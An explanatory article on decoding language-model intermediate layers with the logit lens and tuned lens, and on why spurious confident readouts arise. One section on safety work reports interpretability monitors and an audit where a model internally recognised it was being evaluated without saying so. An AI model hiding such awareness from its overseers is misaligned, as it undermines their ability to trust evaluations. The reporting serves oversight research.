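# Spurious confident readouts when decoding a language model's intermediate layers into words

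## Reading words from a model's intermediate layers

A large language model turns text into predictions by passing it through a stack of layers, each of which produces long lists of numbers called activations. People cannot read these numbers directly, so researchers in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks, have built tools that translate activations into words. One such tool, a *lens*, decodes an intermediate activation into a ranked list of items from the model's vocabulary. That list, or often just its top few entries, is the *readout* at that layer and position in the text.

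Many readouts make sense, but at some layers a lens gives a high probability to a word with no visible connection to the text. The model may have been computing something related to that word, or the decoder may have produced it from almost no signal. Knowing how a model normally gets from text to words helps to tell which.

### From text to a probability for every token

A model reads and writes *tokens*, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 50,257 of them. An embedding matrix turns each token of the input into a vector, 1,600 numbers long in the largest GPT-2. This vector is the start of the *residual stream*: the vector that a transformer (the design behind nearly all current language models) keeps at each token position, and to which every layer adds its output. The adding matters. A layer never replaces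 the vector. It computes an update from the stream at its own position and at earlier ones, and puts that update on top of what is already there. Write h_l for the stream after layer l, and h_L for the stream after the last layer. Then:

h_L = h_l + (the updates from all the layers after l)

After the last layer, the model converts a vector of 1,600 numbers into a probability for each of the 50,257 tokens in its vocabulary. A final normalisation first rescales the vector to a standard size. The *unembedding matrix*, W_U, which has one row per token, then gives each token a score, called a *logit*. The more closely the vector points along a token's row, the higher that token's logit. *Softmax* turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each one and dividing by the sum of the results, so three tokens with logits of 5, 3 and 1 get probabilities of 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016.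 The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding ten to all three would not change them.

*Entropy* measures how widely the probability spreads. It is the sum of −p log₂ p over all tokens. It is zero bits when one token has all the probability and about 15.6 bits when 50,257 tokens share it equally. The three-token example has an entropy of 0.64 bits, out of a maximum of about 1.6. People call a low-entropy readout "confident", which is fine as long as the word refers only to the shape of the distribution.

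### The logit lens

Nothing in the last two steps requires the vector to come from the last layer. The stream has the same length all the way up, so one can take it from the middle of the stack and put it through the same normalisation and the same matrix:

readout at layer l = softmax(W_U norm(h_l))

This is the *logit lens*, which the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist introduced in the 2020 blog post *interpreting GPT*. Comparing the formula with the equation for h_L shows that it gives the prediction the model would have made if every layer after l had added nothing.

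The post's main example runs the largest GPT-2 over part of the abstract of the GPT-3 paper and prints the top token at every second layer. The readouts roughly progress from nonsense at some very early layers to shallow guesses, which are words of the right part of speech or register, and then to better guesses, which often get close to the final distribution long before the last layer. Not every position goes through all these phases. After "We train GPT-3, an aut", the lens first returned "oreceptor", which would make "autoreceptor", and only later the correct "oregressive". After "model with 175", the early guess was "million" and the final output was a comma, but the paper has "billion".

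nostalgebraist gave a good reason to doubt that this should work. Imagine a model that performs the same computation as GPT-2, except that each layer begins by rotating the vector arbitrarily. All the information survives, but the intermediate vectors no longer line up with the rows of W_U, so the lens returns gibberish. The post gives two reasons why the lens works better on GPT-2. First, layers add to the stream, so it is easier to keep the same coordinates than to change them. Second, training usually includes weight decay, which penalises the squares of the weights and so favours several small changes over one large one. Two steps of size one half incur a penalty of ¼ + ¼ = ½, while a single step of size one incurs a penalty of 1. The vector should therefore move towards the output gradually, in a form that W_U can read throughout.

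That is a plausible explanation of a general tendency, but it guarantees nothing about a given layer of a given model. A year later, nostalgebraist added that a variant of the decoder made some other models much easier to read, which suggests that the readout depends partly on the decoder. In *Lenses*, a course chapter on these methods, Goswami and Bompilwar (2024) list the limits that Belrose and colleagues later found. The logit lens worked poorly on some other models, including BLOOM and OPT 125M. At intermediate layers, it favoured certain words more than the model's final output did. The intermediate vectors had also drifted from the form that the final layer takes as input.

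### Spurious readouts and underdetermined layers

The readouts from GPT-2's earliest layers are often common continuations of the current word, as we would expect if those layers held a naive guess at the next word. But nostalgebraist remarked that they are just as often "weird nonsense like 'Garland'".

A *spurious readout* is one whose top tokens come from the decoder, or from background components of the activation (parts of the vector that are present more or less regardless of the text), rather than from content the model has computed about this input. "Garland" is very probably one. But the post classed it as nonsense by eye, which is an unreliable method. Readers find "enormous" reasonable after "GPT-3, an" because they can think of a reason for it, and some tokens that look absurd have a reason that no reader happens to think of.

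Spurious readouts are to be expected at an *underdetermined layer*, where the activation holds too little content, in the form the lens reads, to determine the top token. The lens still returns a top token, because softmax spreads a total probability of one over the vocabulary and some token has to rank first. Even an activation close to noise can decode to a word with high probability.

The definition includes the words "in the form the lens reads" because a layer is underdetermined with respect to a particular decoder. The rotated model holds as much information at each layer as GPT-2 does, but its middle layers would be underdetermined for the logit lens. A different decoder may recover a lot of information from the same vector. Nonsense readouts therefore don't show that the model had computed nothing by that point.

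### What a surprising token can be

Calling a token spurious means ruling out some alternatives, and there are three that matter.

A word read from an intermediate layer may be an early guess at the output. For example, "oreceptor" was a reasonable way to finish a word beginning "aut", but later layers replaced it with something better. Although the guess was wrong, the model did derive it from the text so far.

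A decoded word that appears in neither the prompt nor the output may be an *intermediate concept*, something the model computes on the way to its answer. Suppose a prompt asks for the currency of the country whose capital is Lima. A model may well arrive at "Peru" on the way to "sol", and "Peru" would then be a correct readout at a middle layer. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) report internal reasoning that never reaches the output. They read it with the Jacobian lens, a decoder they designed to surface the concepts a model is poised to put into words. Anthropic's plain-language account of the same work, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), stresses that an active pattern for a word does not mean that the model is saying the word.

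A readout may also be an echo of the input, a token from the prompt that is still legible in the stream. nostalgebraist almost never saw the input token at the top of a readout in GPT-2, even though the stream starts out as that token's embedding and GPT-2 uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding. nostalgebraist at first concluded that the model discards its input immediately, based on plots of the KL divergence (a measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another) between each layer and the final output. Two commenters, Gurkenglas and algon33, suggested comparing each layer with the input as well, and this comparison showed a far smaller jump after the first layer. Input tokens often kept ranks in the hundreds or thousands out of 50,257, where rank 500 is still inside the top one per cent. Some tokens kept their rank much better than others. The rare word "plasma",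 in a passage where the model would later have to copy it, stayed strikingly high, while "G" and "PT" in the abstract did not, and the ranks of three commas in the same passage changed in quite different ways.

If the token is none of these, it is an artifact, and the readout is spurious. The word alone is not enough to tell which it is. For example, "Peru" is an intermediate concept in the Lima question, an echo if the prompt mentions Peru, and an artifact if it appears at the same layer for every prompt tested.

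### Why the output cannot settle it

The obvious check on a readout is to compare it with the model's output, and the 2020 post relied heavily on this comparison. It reported whether a layer's top token matched the final one, how highly the layer ranked the final top token, and how far the layer's distribution was from the final distribution. These are good measures of how early a prediction forms, but they fail badly at showing whether a readout is real, because "Peru" and "Garland" count as comparable errors on all three.

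In most of the interesting cases, we should expect a token read from an intermediate layer to disagree with the model's output. An early guess disagrees when later layers have revised it, and an intermediate concept disagrees because it was never a candidate for the next token. An echo usually disagrees too, since text does not often repeat a word immediately. Agreement is better evidence, at least that the token belongs to the forming prediction. But keeping only the tokens that agree would leave just those the model was about to output anyway, and the point of looking inside is mostly to find the others.

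Even a decoded token that passes as real may reflect information that the model doesn't use. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, reviews years of work with probing classifiers, which are small models trained to extract a property, such as a word's syntactic category, from a layer's activations. That work found many kinds of information in networks, but the survey urges care about what the presence of information can show. The same caution applies to lenses, because showing that an activation contains some content takes different evidence from showing that the content affected the answer.

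### Decoded activations in safety work

When lenses were mainly research tools, a spurious readout did little harm beyond producing a confusing plot, but the stakes are now higher. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Jack Lindsey (2026) says Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted from its long-term aim of fully explaining neural networks to safety work that could produce results within 6 to 18 months. One reason is concern that people will be less able to catch problems by reading a model's outputs and written reasoning. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than its predecessors at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Another reason is the growing number of investigations into unwanted behaviour, including cyber exploits against real systems,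 which often depend on working out what a model was "thinking" when it acted. Tools that translate activations into text now support monitors that Anthropic runs in production, but Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

Some of these tools produce sentences rather than a ranked list of tokens. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a model to describe an activation and another to rebuild the activation from the description. The training rewards accurate rebuilding but does not directly reward true descriptions. In the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the method found cases in which the model internally represented its situation as an evaluation without mentioning this in its output. These findings would have failed a check against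 the output, and the team corroborated them with independent methods instead.

Meaningless tokens are still enough of a problem for lenses that developers build countermeasures into the decoder. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, present an improved Jacobian lens called the J++ lens. Its fitting procedure discards groups of activations that produce poor readouts, and a later step filters out spurious tokens.

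## Why an uninformative activation decodes to a confident word

A lens can return a confident word from an activation with no relevant content, even when the code has no bugs. It turns the activation into probabilities using the steps the model applies after its last layer. Training shapes the last layer's output to suit those steps, but it does not do the same for the activation at layer 10. A confident mistake in the final distribution raises the training loss, whereas the result of applying W_U to an intermediate layer does not enter the loss at all. *The Latin Substrate* (2026), a study of how models choose which script to write in, gives this mismatch between layers as the reason logit-lens readouts can be poorly calibrated, especially at early layers, and therefore uses only the last ten layers. (Probabilities are calibrated if things given a probability of 0.8 turn out true about eight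 times in ten.)

### Softmax over random logits

W_U gives every token a logit even when the activation holds no content. The simplest model treats those V logits as independent draws from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation s. The mean doesn't affect softmax, so the outcome depends only on s and V.

Some token has to have the largest logit. In a normal distribution, the share of draws more than x standard deviations above the mean shrinks roughly as e^(−x²/2). Among V draws, the highest should lie near the x at which V e^(−x²/2) falls to one, which gives:

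largest logit ≈ s √(2 ln V)

For a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, this is 4.85s. To turn it into a probability, we need the sum that softmax divides by. The average of e^z over normal draws is e^(s²/2), so the sum is about V e^(s²/2), and:

top probability ≈ e^(s √(2 ln V)) / (V e^(s²/2))

At s = 1, the top token's estimated probability is 128 divided by 211,000, or about 0.0006. This is slightly too high, because the largest of 128,000 draws averages 4.45 standard deviations rather than 4.85. Using 4.45 gives 0.0004. Both probabilities are low, but a plot that prints only the top token at each layer shows such a token the same way as one with a probability of 0.9. The main plots in *interpreting GPT* also colour each cell by the top token's logit, but this is of limited help, because a high logit doesn't imply a high probability when the other logits are high too.

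The top probability climbs quickly as the logits spread out, even though there is no content in any of these cases. With the more exact figure for the maximum, it is about 0.008 at s = 2, 0.05 at s = 3, and above 0.1 at s = 4. An equal share would be 0.000008.

To see why the probability concentrates, consider how much of it lies at each height. About V e^(−x²/2) tokens have a logit near x standard deviations above the mean, and each contributes e^(sx) to the sum. The product, V e^(sx − x²/2), is largest at x = s. So at s = 1, most of the probability is on tokens about one standard deviation up, and there are a great many of those: roughly 20,000 tokens share half of it. At s = 3, around 170 tokens share nearly half. But there are hardly any tokens beyond √(2 ln V) standard deviations. Once s exceeds that height, the peak of the product lies where no tokens exist, and the few highest ones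 hold most of the probability. The threshold is therefore:

s = √(2 ln V)

which is 4.85 for 128,000 tokens.

This is the random energy model, which the physicist Bernard Derrida solved in 1981 as a simple model of a disordered material. Its energy levels are independent normal variables, and softmax gives the probability that the material is in each state. As the material cools below a critical temperature, the probability goes from being spread over a huge number of ordinary states to being concentrated on a handful of extreme ones. *Top Singular Value in Sum-Products of Random Matrices* (2026) restates the result for any number m of normal terms, with the transition at √(2 ln m). The transition is sharp only with infinitely many levels, and *Finite size corrections in the random energy model and the replica approach* (2014) presents a method for calculating the corrections for smaller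 systems. A real vocabulary is small enough that the transition is gradual, so the top token already has a noticeable probability at s = 3.

The same mathematics appears inside transformers. *Attention over noisy examples* (Alemanno, 2026) analyses a softmax attention step that compares a query with M stored examples, and finds that the logits within a class behave as Derrida's energy levels. The weights freeze when the logits' spread, s, reaches √(2 ln M). Above this spread, for large M, the sum of the squared weights averages 1 − √(2 ln M)/s. Applied to a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, this formula gives one half at s = 9.7. The top probability is always at least the sum of the squared probabilities, so at that spread random logits would give the top token an average probability of at least one half.

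Vocabulary size has little influence on the threshold, which is 4.65 for GPT-2's 50,257 tokens and about 5 for a vocabulary of 250,000. The spread of the logits, s, affects entropy far more. Well below the threshold, the entropy is about ln V − s²/2 in natural units. For 128,000 tokens, it falls from a maximum of 17 bits to about 16 at s = 1 and to between 10 and 11 at s = 3.

A collapsed distribution can still be informative. In Alemanno's attention layer, the weights freeze onto the stored example closest to the query, which can be a good answer. On the standard image datasets MNIST and fashion-MNIST, accuracy was highest beyond the freezing point. A concentrated distribution shows that the logits are widely spread, but that spread can come from either content or chance.

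### What changes when logits are correlated

Real logits are not independent, because GPT-2 computes all 50,257 of them from the same 1,600 numbers. The logits of tokens with similar rows in W_U rise and fall together.

The assumption that logits are normally distributed is better supported. Gurnee and colleagues measured the excess kurtosis of Jacobian-lens logits, which is zero for a normal distribution and positive when the tails are heavier. It stayed near zero through about the first third of the layers. But in those layers, the vectors that the lens uses for different tokens lay in a small subspace, which makes their logits strongly correlated, so a bell-shaped histogram of logits is not evidence that they are independent.

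Some of the correlation has no effect. If every row of W_U shares a component, that component adds the same amount to every logit, and softmax cancels it. Alemanno uses this cancellation when comparing examples within a class. So s should mean the spread of logits across the vocabulary within one readout. The variation of one token's logit from text to text includes the shared part, so it can overstate s.

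Correlation among groups of tokens matters more. Rows for "dog", "Dog" and "dogs" probably point in similar directions, so an activation that lies near one will lie near the others. Suppose, as an extreme case, that the 128,000 tokens formed 1,000 groups whose members always had equal logits. The threshold would fall to √(2 ln 1,000), or 3.7, and the probability would collapse onto a group instead of a single token. The top ten tokens would then look related, but their coherence would come entirely from W_U, even though people often take a coherent list as a sign that the readout is real.

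Actual correlations are more complicated than this, and no single correction covers them. *Localization and free energy asymptotics in disordered statistical mechanics* (2019) describes generalised random energy models with correlated levels, which one can tune to have any number of transitions. In a vocabulary, the probability might settle first on a broad group of words and then, at a larger spread, on one word in that group. The paper also mentions a correlated model whose free energy, the quantity that reveals the transition, is the same as in Derrida's independent case. So 4.85 is a useful order of magnitude, but one has to measure the spread at which a given model's readouts collapse.

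There is some direct evidence that a decoder can make random input look coherent. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) decoded vectors from the weights of a small model, Pythia 125M, and scored each list of top tokens by how similar the tokens' meanings were. As a control, they decoded weight matrices with randomly shuffled entries. With the logit lens, shuffled matrices scored about 0.07 and real ones between 0.07 and 0.12. With the tuned lens, which adds a learned correction for each layer, shuffled matrices scored 0.12 to 0.15, at least as high as the best real ones had with the logit lens. These were weights rather than activations, but a reader looking only at the lists could likewise have mistaken random input for meaningful input. Most real vectors in the attention weights were no more coherent than random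 ones, and a minority with high scores accounted for the difference between the two groups.

### Normalisation discards the length of the activation

Random logits need a wide spread to look confident. The final normalisation prevents a weak activation from producing small logits, so the size of the logits doesn't reveal that the activation was weak.

The usual version, called LayerNorm, subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and then applies a learned gain and shift to each entry. Multiplying the whole vector by a positive number c multiplies both the mean and the standard deviation by c, so c cancels:

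norm(c h) = norm(h)

For example, the vectors (3, −1, 2, −4) and (0.03, −0.01, 0.02, −0.04) both become (1.10, −0.37, 0.73, −1.46) before the gain and shift. The second vector is a hundred times shorter, but every lens that ends with this step returns the same readout for both. Many newer models use RMSNorm, a variant that doesn't subtract the mean but cancels the vector's length in the same way. The length affects the result only when the activation is almost zero, because the denominator includes a tiny constant to prevent division by zero.

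Suppose an activation would give logits with a spread of 0.05 without normalisation. The top token would have about 1.25 times an equal share of the probability, and this nearly flat readout would correctly suggest that the activation is uninformative. If normalisation lengthens the vector a hundredfold, the spread becomes 5, which is past the threshold, and the same activation decodes to a confident word.

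Multiplying all the logits by the same positive number does not change their order, though. As Belrose and colleagues point out, both softmax and the normalisation can usually be left out if only the ranking of the tokens matters. So the rescaling explains how a tiny lead over the other tokens can become a large probability, but not why "Garland" came top of a readout.

Normalisation also fixes the spread that an arbitrary activation will produce. Before the gain and shift, a normalised vector of d numbers has length √d. The cosine between two unrelated directions in d dimensions averages zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√d. A token's logit is the length of its row times the length of the vector times the cosine between them, so across random directions it has a standard deviation of:

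(length of row) × √d × 1/√d = length of row

So for an activation pointing in a random direction, s equals the typical length of a row of W_U after the learned gains are multiplied into the rows, regardless of the activation itself. A model with 128,000 tokens would produce almost flat readouts from noise if its rows had length 1, but confident ones if they had length 5. Two models can therefore differ greatly in how confident their spurious readouts look even if their middle-layer activations are equally uninformative.

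The same arithmetic shows roughly how closely an activation must match a token's row to outrank chance matches. In the largest GPT-2, with d = 1,600, the cosine between a random direction and a row has a standard deviation of 0.025, and the best accidental match among 50,257 tokens should have a cosine of about 0.11. Suppose the activation contains something about Peru, and its cosine with the row for "Peru" is 0.05. That is two standard deviations above zero, yet about 1,100 tokens would score higher by chance. The layer is underdetermined in practice because the content is present and even measurable, but another token ranks first. The input tokens that *interpreting GPT* found at ranks in the hundreds or thousands may well have been outranked in this way.

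Normalisation preserves the proportion between the content and everything else in the vector, and this proportion is often low. Even in the layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5 where the Jacobian lens worked well, Gurnee and colleagues found that the directions it reads accounted for no more than a tenth of the activation's variance. The rest is rescaled in the same way and also contributes to the logits.

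### Layers that use other coordinates

The activations discussed so far have themselves been uninformative. But in some real models, as in nostalgebraist's imaginary rotated GPT-2, the middle layers contain information that W_U cannot decode.

GPT-Neo-2.7B, an open model from the research group EleutherAI, is a clear case. Belrose and colleagues ran it on an excerpt from the abstract of the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, and decoded the top token at every layer. With the logit lens, they found nothing interpretable before layer 21, about two thirds of the way up. They had even used an easier version of the method, which nostalgebraist devised in 2021 after the original had failed on the GPT-Neo models. This version puts the intermediate vector through the model's last layer before decoding it:

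readout at layer l = softmax(W_U norm(h_l + F_L(h_l)))

where F_L is the update that the last layer computes. The extra layer gives the vector a chance to move into the output's coordinates, and it rescued only part of the stack.

GPT-Neo's lower layers must have contained information, because everything the upper layers use has to pass through the layer-20 residual stream at the current position or an earlier one.

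The logit lens fails differently on BLOOM, a large multilingual model. In the 560-million-parameter version, it gives the input token a very high probability at many layers and positions. For both BLOOM and the small model OPT-125M, the input token is often the top result in more than half the layers. These results don't show how a prediction forms, and someone who learned to use the lens on GPT-2, where the input token almost never ranks first, could easily misread them.

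According to the documentation for *Tuned Lens*, the software accompanying Belrose and colleagues' paper, representations may be "rotated, shifted, or stretched from layer to layer". Each of these changes affects the readout differently.

A rotation leaves the activation pointing in an arbitrary direction relative to the rows of W_U. The logits then have the same spread and top probabilities as the random draws described earlier. But the rotation is fixed, so the same content gives the same wrong word every time. For example, a model's direction for Peru at layer 12 might happen to lie near the output row for "Garland". "Garland" would then be a reliable sign of Peru, appearing whenever the model represented Peru and not otherwise. Repeating the prompt, or trying another about Peru, would produce "Garland" again and seem to confirm the mistaken reading.

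The logit lens treats the updates from all layers after layer l as zero, and Belrose and colleagues object that zero is an arbitrary choice. If those updates average to a vector m that is far from zero, the model can come to rely on m as a constant part of its final calculation, but the lens leaves m out. Before normalisation, this omission changes the logit of token t by −w_t · m on every input, where w_t is the token's row of the unembedding matrix. Tokens that m would have suppressed get an undeserved advantage in every readout from layer l, so we should expect some of them to appear in the readouts of unrelated prompts.

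A stretch changes the relative sizes of the coordinates. In the most extreme cases, a few outlier dimensions have very high variance and can dominate a readout by themselves.

This is not limited to GPT-Neo. Belrose and colleagues compared the covariance matrices of different layers, which describe how the coordinates vary together, in Pythia 12B, a larger model in the same family as Pythia 125M. Layers farther apart had less similar matrices, even after the team removed two outlier dimensions, and the final layer often differed sharply from those before it. This is a problem for the logit lens, which applies the final layer's decoder to every layer.

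Recent models have the problem too. Gurnee and colleagues studied a prompt on which Claude Sonnet 4.5 represented "color" and "Mars" in its intermediate layers before answering "red". With layers numbered from 0 to 100, the logit lens returned fragments such as "vah" and "valea" below layer 58. The Jacobian lens, which corrects for changes between layers, decoded "color" in part of that range, so the logit lens was at least partly responsible for the nonsense there. In roughly the first third of the model, however, the Jacobian lens was just as noisy, and the noise could equally be due to mismatched coordinates or a lack of verbal content.

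### Tokens that come top by default

With a real output layer, some tokens are more likely to come top than others. Every token would be equally likely if all rows of W_U had the same length and the activations pointed in random directions.

Row length has a large effect on which tokens come top. The standard deviation of a token's logit equals the length of its row, so a token with a longer row gets more extreme logits in both directions, but only the high ones put it in a list of top tokens. In a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens where one row is 1.5 times as long as the others, an ordinary token comes top for about one random activation in 128,000. The token with the longer row needs a logit only about three of its own standard deviations above the mean to beat the rest, so it comes top about once in 600. A hundred such tokens, which need not share anything except row length, would together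 account for roughly one spurious readout in six or seven.

Background components of the activation add to the unevenness. Multiplied by W_U, they raise or lower each token's logit by a fixed amount at that layer. Tokens with long rows in W_U again get the largest shifts, and if the background is strong enough, the same token ranks first everywhere.

The output layer can add a fixed score to each token, regardless of the input. Some models have an explicit bias for each token, and the learned shift in LayerNorm has the same effect because multiplying it by W_U gives a constant for each token. Training may store token frequencies in these constants, since a model with no information about the next token would minimise its loss by predicting each token at its frequency in the training text. If so, we would expect an uninformative activation to decode to "the" or a comma.

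*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) sorted top-ranked tokens by frequency and found that most tokens in early logit-lens readouts came from outside the 1,000 most frequent. The paper's most likely explanation is that this group is by far the largest, with tens of thousands of tokens. This fits the model of random logits well, since a uniform draw from GPT-2's vocabulary would produce one of the 1,000 most common tokens only 2 per cent of the time. With the tuned lens, common tokens did dominate. One possible reason is that models build up much of their frequency bias through the average updates of later layers, which the logit lens omits and the tuned lens can learn. A word decoded from an early layer is not more likely to be meaningful because it is rare.

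Belrose and colleagues measured how unevenly the logit lens treats tokens by averaging its readouts at each layer over a large body of text and comparing the result with the average of the final outputs. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the KL divergence between the two was 4 to 5 bits at most layers. Between the final outputs of the smallest and largest Pythia models they compared, it was only 0.0068 bits. The KL divergence doesn't show which tokens the lens favours, or whether a few of them take most of the probability. A layer whose readouts averaged out to a flat distribution would also score several bits, because real text uses some tokens far more often than others. The measurement does show that part of the change from one layer to the next is predictable without seeing the text. When a favoured token falls in the ranking between an intermediate layer and the output, the drop may therefore not reflect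 any change in the model's prediction.

Better evidence that particular words come up by default comes from a different decoder. Gurnee and colleagues built a "template lens" for words that span several tokens, using the model's average activation just before each word. A small set of words ranked near the top in a high proportion of transcripts where they had no apparent relevance. The team filtered these words out of the vocabulary, which they described as effective but unprincipled.

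Under-trained tokens are another likely source. Developers usually fix the vocabulary before training the model, often using a different collection of text, so it can include strings that the model then hardly ever meets, such as usernames or scraps of code. To see what happens to their rows, consider one step of plain gradient descent at one position:

change in w_t = −η (p_t − y_t) x

Here η is the step size, x is the normalised final vector, p_t is the probability the model gave to token t, and y_t is 1 if t was the correct next token and 0 otherwise. A common token is regularly correct, and each time its row moves towards x. For a token that never occurs, y_t is always 0, so every step moves its row away from x, and the steps shrink to nothing as p_t approaches zero. This row ends up as its random starting value minus some multiple of the typical final vector.

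At the last layer, this gives under-trained tokens reliably low logits, as it should. But an intermediate activation may lack the typical final direction or even point against it. The logits of under-trained tokens are then no longer lowered, or are even raised, and this happens to all of these tokens at once because their rows moved in the same direction. They can therefore fill the top of a middle-layer readout even when the model is never close to outputting them. How often this happens depends on the length of their rows. Weight decay shrinks rows that training rarely reinforces, and if it has made them very short, these tokens will seldom rank at the top of any readout.

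### What each cause looks like

Several of these causes usually act together. For example, a coordinate mismatch can produce the arbitrary direction, a long row can determine which word ranks first, and the normalisation can make that word's lead look large. The signs below can therefore suggest a cause but not prove it.

| Cause | Visible sign |
|---|---|
| Softmax over random logits | Unrelated words that change from one position or layer to the next, with more confidence where the logits are more widely spread |
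| Correlated rows in W_U | Top tokens that are variants of one another or share a theme, with no link to the text |
| Normalisation | The same readout after multiplying the activation by any positive number; very short activations that decode as confidently as long ones |
| Rotated coordinates | Fragments through a long run of layers, then sensible words fairly suddenly near the output; the same wrong word whenever the same content is present |
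| Missing average update from later layers | The same tokens at one layer on unrelated prompts, fading as the remaining layers add their updates |
| Input still dominant in the stream, as in BLOOM | The current input token on top through many layers |
| Long rows in W_U | A small set of otherwise unrelated tokens that keeps recurring across texts |
| Frequency bias in the output layer | Very common words and punctuation, whatever the text |
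| Under-trained tokens | Odd strings that hardly occur in ordinary text, often several together, which disappear before the output |

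## Choosing a decoder: the tuned lens

The *tuned lens*, which Belrose and colleagues introduced in 2023, directly addresses two of the causes in the table above. It adds back any average update from later layers that the logit lens leaves out, and it converts a layer's coordinates when the layer uses different ones. It predicts the model's output from a middle layer much better than the logit lens does, but that doesn't make it better at showing what the layer contains.

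### The translator and its training

Belrose and colleagues built the lens in two steps. They first replaced the logit lens's assumption that later layers add nothing with a learned constant vector b_l, one for each layer:

readout at layer l = softmax(W_U norm(h_l + b_l))

They then added a learned matrix A_l, which multiplies the activation before the constant goes in:

readout at layer l = softmax(W_U norm(A_l h_l + b_l))

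The matrix A_l can undo a rotation or a stretch, and the constant b_l can supply the missing average. Together they are the layer's *translator*. If A_l is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, and b_l is zero, the tuned lens is the same as the logit lens.

The translator is fairly small because it reuses the model's own W_U. For the largest GPT-2, A_l has 2.6 million entries, while new unembedding matrices for each layer would have 80 million each. Belrose and colleagues found that training a new unembedding took many more steps and larger batches, and often gave worse predictions.

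Training leaves the model's weights alone and adjusts only the translators. At each position, it compares the readout q with the model's final distribution p and reduces the KL divergence between them:

KL(p, q) = sum over tokens of p log(p/q)

The translator is trained to match the model's own output, p, rather than the next token in the text, so training doesn't push it to learn anything about language that the model hasn't learned. It can still learn information that layer l doesn't encode, because the layers above l helped produce p.

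In the original procedure, every translator started as the identity and trained for 250 steps of 262,144 tokens each, or about 66 million tokens. The optimiser was stochastic gradient descent with momentum and a small weight decay. Where possible, the text came from the validation data of the model's own pretraining. Training a full set of translators took less than an hour on one machine with eight A40 graphics cards. These details don't seem to matter much. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) trained translators for Pythia with a newer optimiser on 100 million tokens of different text, and their layer-by-layer scores correlated at 0.94 to 0.99 with those from the released lens.

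### What tuning gains

The logit lens had a bias of 4 to 5 bits at most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B. A bias of 4 bits means that the lens typically gives a token one sixteenth of the probability it should have, when tokens are weighted by how often the model predicts them. The tuned lens had a much smaller bias in the same model.

Belrose and colleagues care about this bias because they want to treat the sequence of readouts as a belief that the model updates layer by layer. A rational agent can't predict which way its beliefs will move, because it would then have reason to move them now. The logit lens breaks this rule, since someone who knew which tokens it underrated could bet on them at layer 10's odds and profit on average by the last layer.

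The paper's other main measure is perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens a predictor is choosing between. The tuned lens had lower perplexity than the logit lens at every depth, in both the Pythia family and the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX. The tuned lens's results also varied less between separately trained models.

Tuning doesn't always change how predictions develop across layers. *Darkness Visible* (Balogh, 2026) found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small with both lenses. Top-token accuracy rose by about 1 to 2 percentage points per layer at first, then by 5 to 6 at layers 7 to 9. Low accuracy in early layers also means little without a baseline. According to *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, "the" makes up 4 to 5 per cent of English Wikipedia, so a decoder that always returned "the" would be right about that often.

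Tuning clearly helps at some later layers. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* scores how well a lens picks up families of facts at each layer. For geography, tuning raised the score from 0.260 to 0.698 at layer 22 of a Gemma model. At layer 27 of a Qwen model, where the logit lens had failed almost completely, tuning raised it from 0.002 to 0.576.

Belrose and colleagues also checked whether the lens relies on the same parts of the activation as the model. They searched for the directions whose removal most changed the readout, then removed those directions from the model's activations and measured the change in its output. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, the two effects had a rank correlation of 0.89, and no direction had a large effect on the lens but a small one on the model. This is good evidence about how the lens uses the activation, but it doesn't test the constant b_l. They removed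 each direction by setting it to its average value across the data, which left b_l unchanged, so a lens could pass this test even if most of its readout came from b_l.

### A learned constant in the early layers

Suppose an activation tells the translator nothing about the next token. The translator still has to return something, and the best it can do is return one fixed distribution q at every position. Write p̄ for the average of the model's final distributions. The training loss then splits into two parts:

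average KL(p, q) = average KL(p, p̄) + KL(p̄, q)

The first part doesn't depend on q, and the second is zero only when q equals p̄. So the best readout of an uninformative activation is the model's average output. Tokens such as "the" and the comma rank highest in it, each with a probability of perhaps a few per cent.

The translator can get close to this with b_l alone. If b_l is much longer than the activation h_l, their sum points in nearly the same direction for every text, and normalisation removes the remaining difference in length. A single fixed vector can hold a rough ranking of the vocabulary by frequency. GPT-2 already has such a vector. The forum post *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* reports that the constant score GPT-2's final step adds to each token has a correlation of 0.656 with the logarithm of the token's frequency.

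Gurnee and colleagues found that this is largely what happens in the first third of Claude Sonnet 4.5 (layers 0 to 33 on their scale of 0 to 100). They compared the direction that each lens uses for each token, which depends on A_l but not on b_l. The tuned lens's directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.9 with the logit lens's, so A_l was close to the identity. The two lenses still gave very different readouts, but when the team removed b_l, the KL divergence between the readouts fell almost to zero. They concluded that the tuned lens's advantage at these depths comes only from the constant b_l, and that the lens therefore does not use the input.

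The experiment supports the first half of that conclusion well. The second half is a little too strong, because h_l is still part of the sum and can affect which common word ranks first. But tuning adds the same thing to every text in these layers.

It is less certain that the early activations contain no information a better matrix could use. Belrose and colleagues initialize A_l to the identity, so a matrix that is still close to the identity after training could mean either that no change would have helped or that training was too short. If Anthropic's translators were initialized the same way, longer training might have produced a more useful matrix. That would not change the source of the existing lens's advantage.

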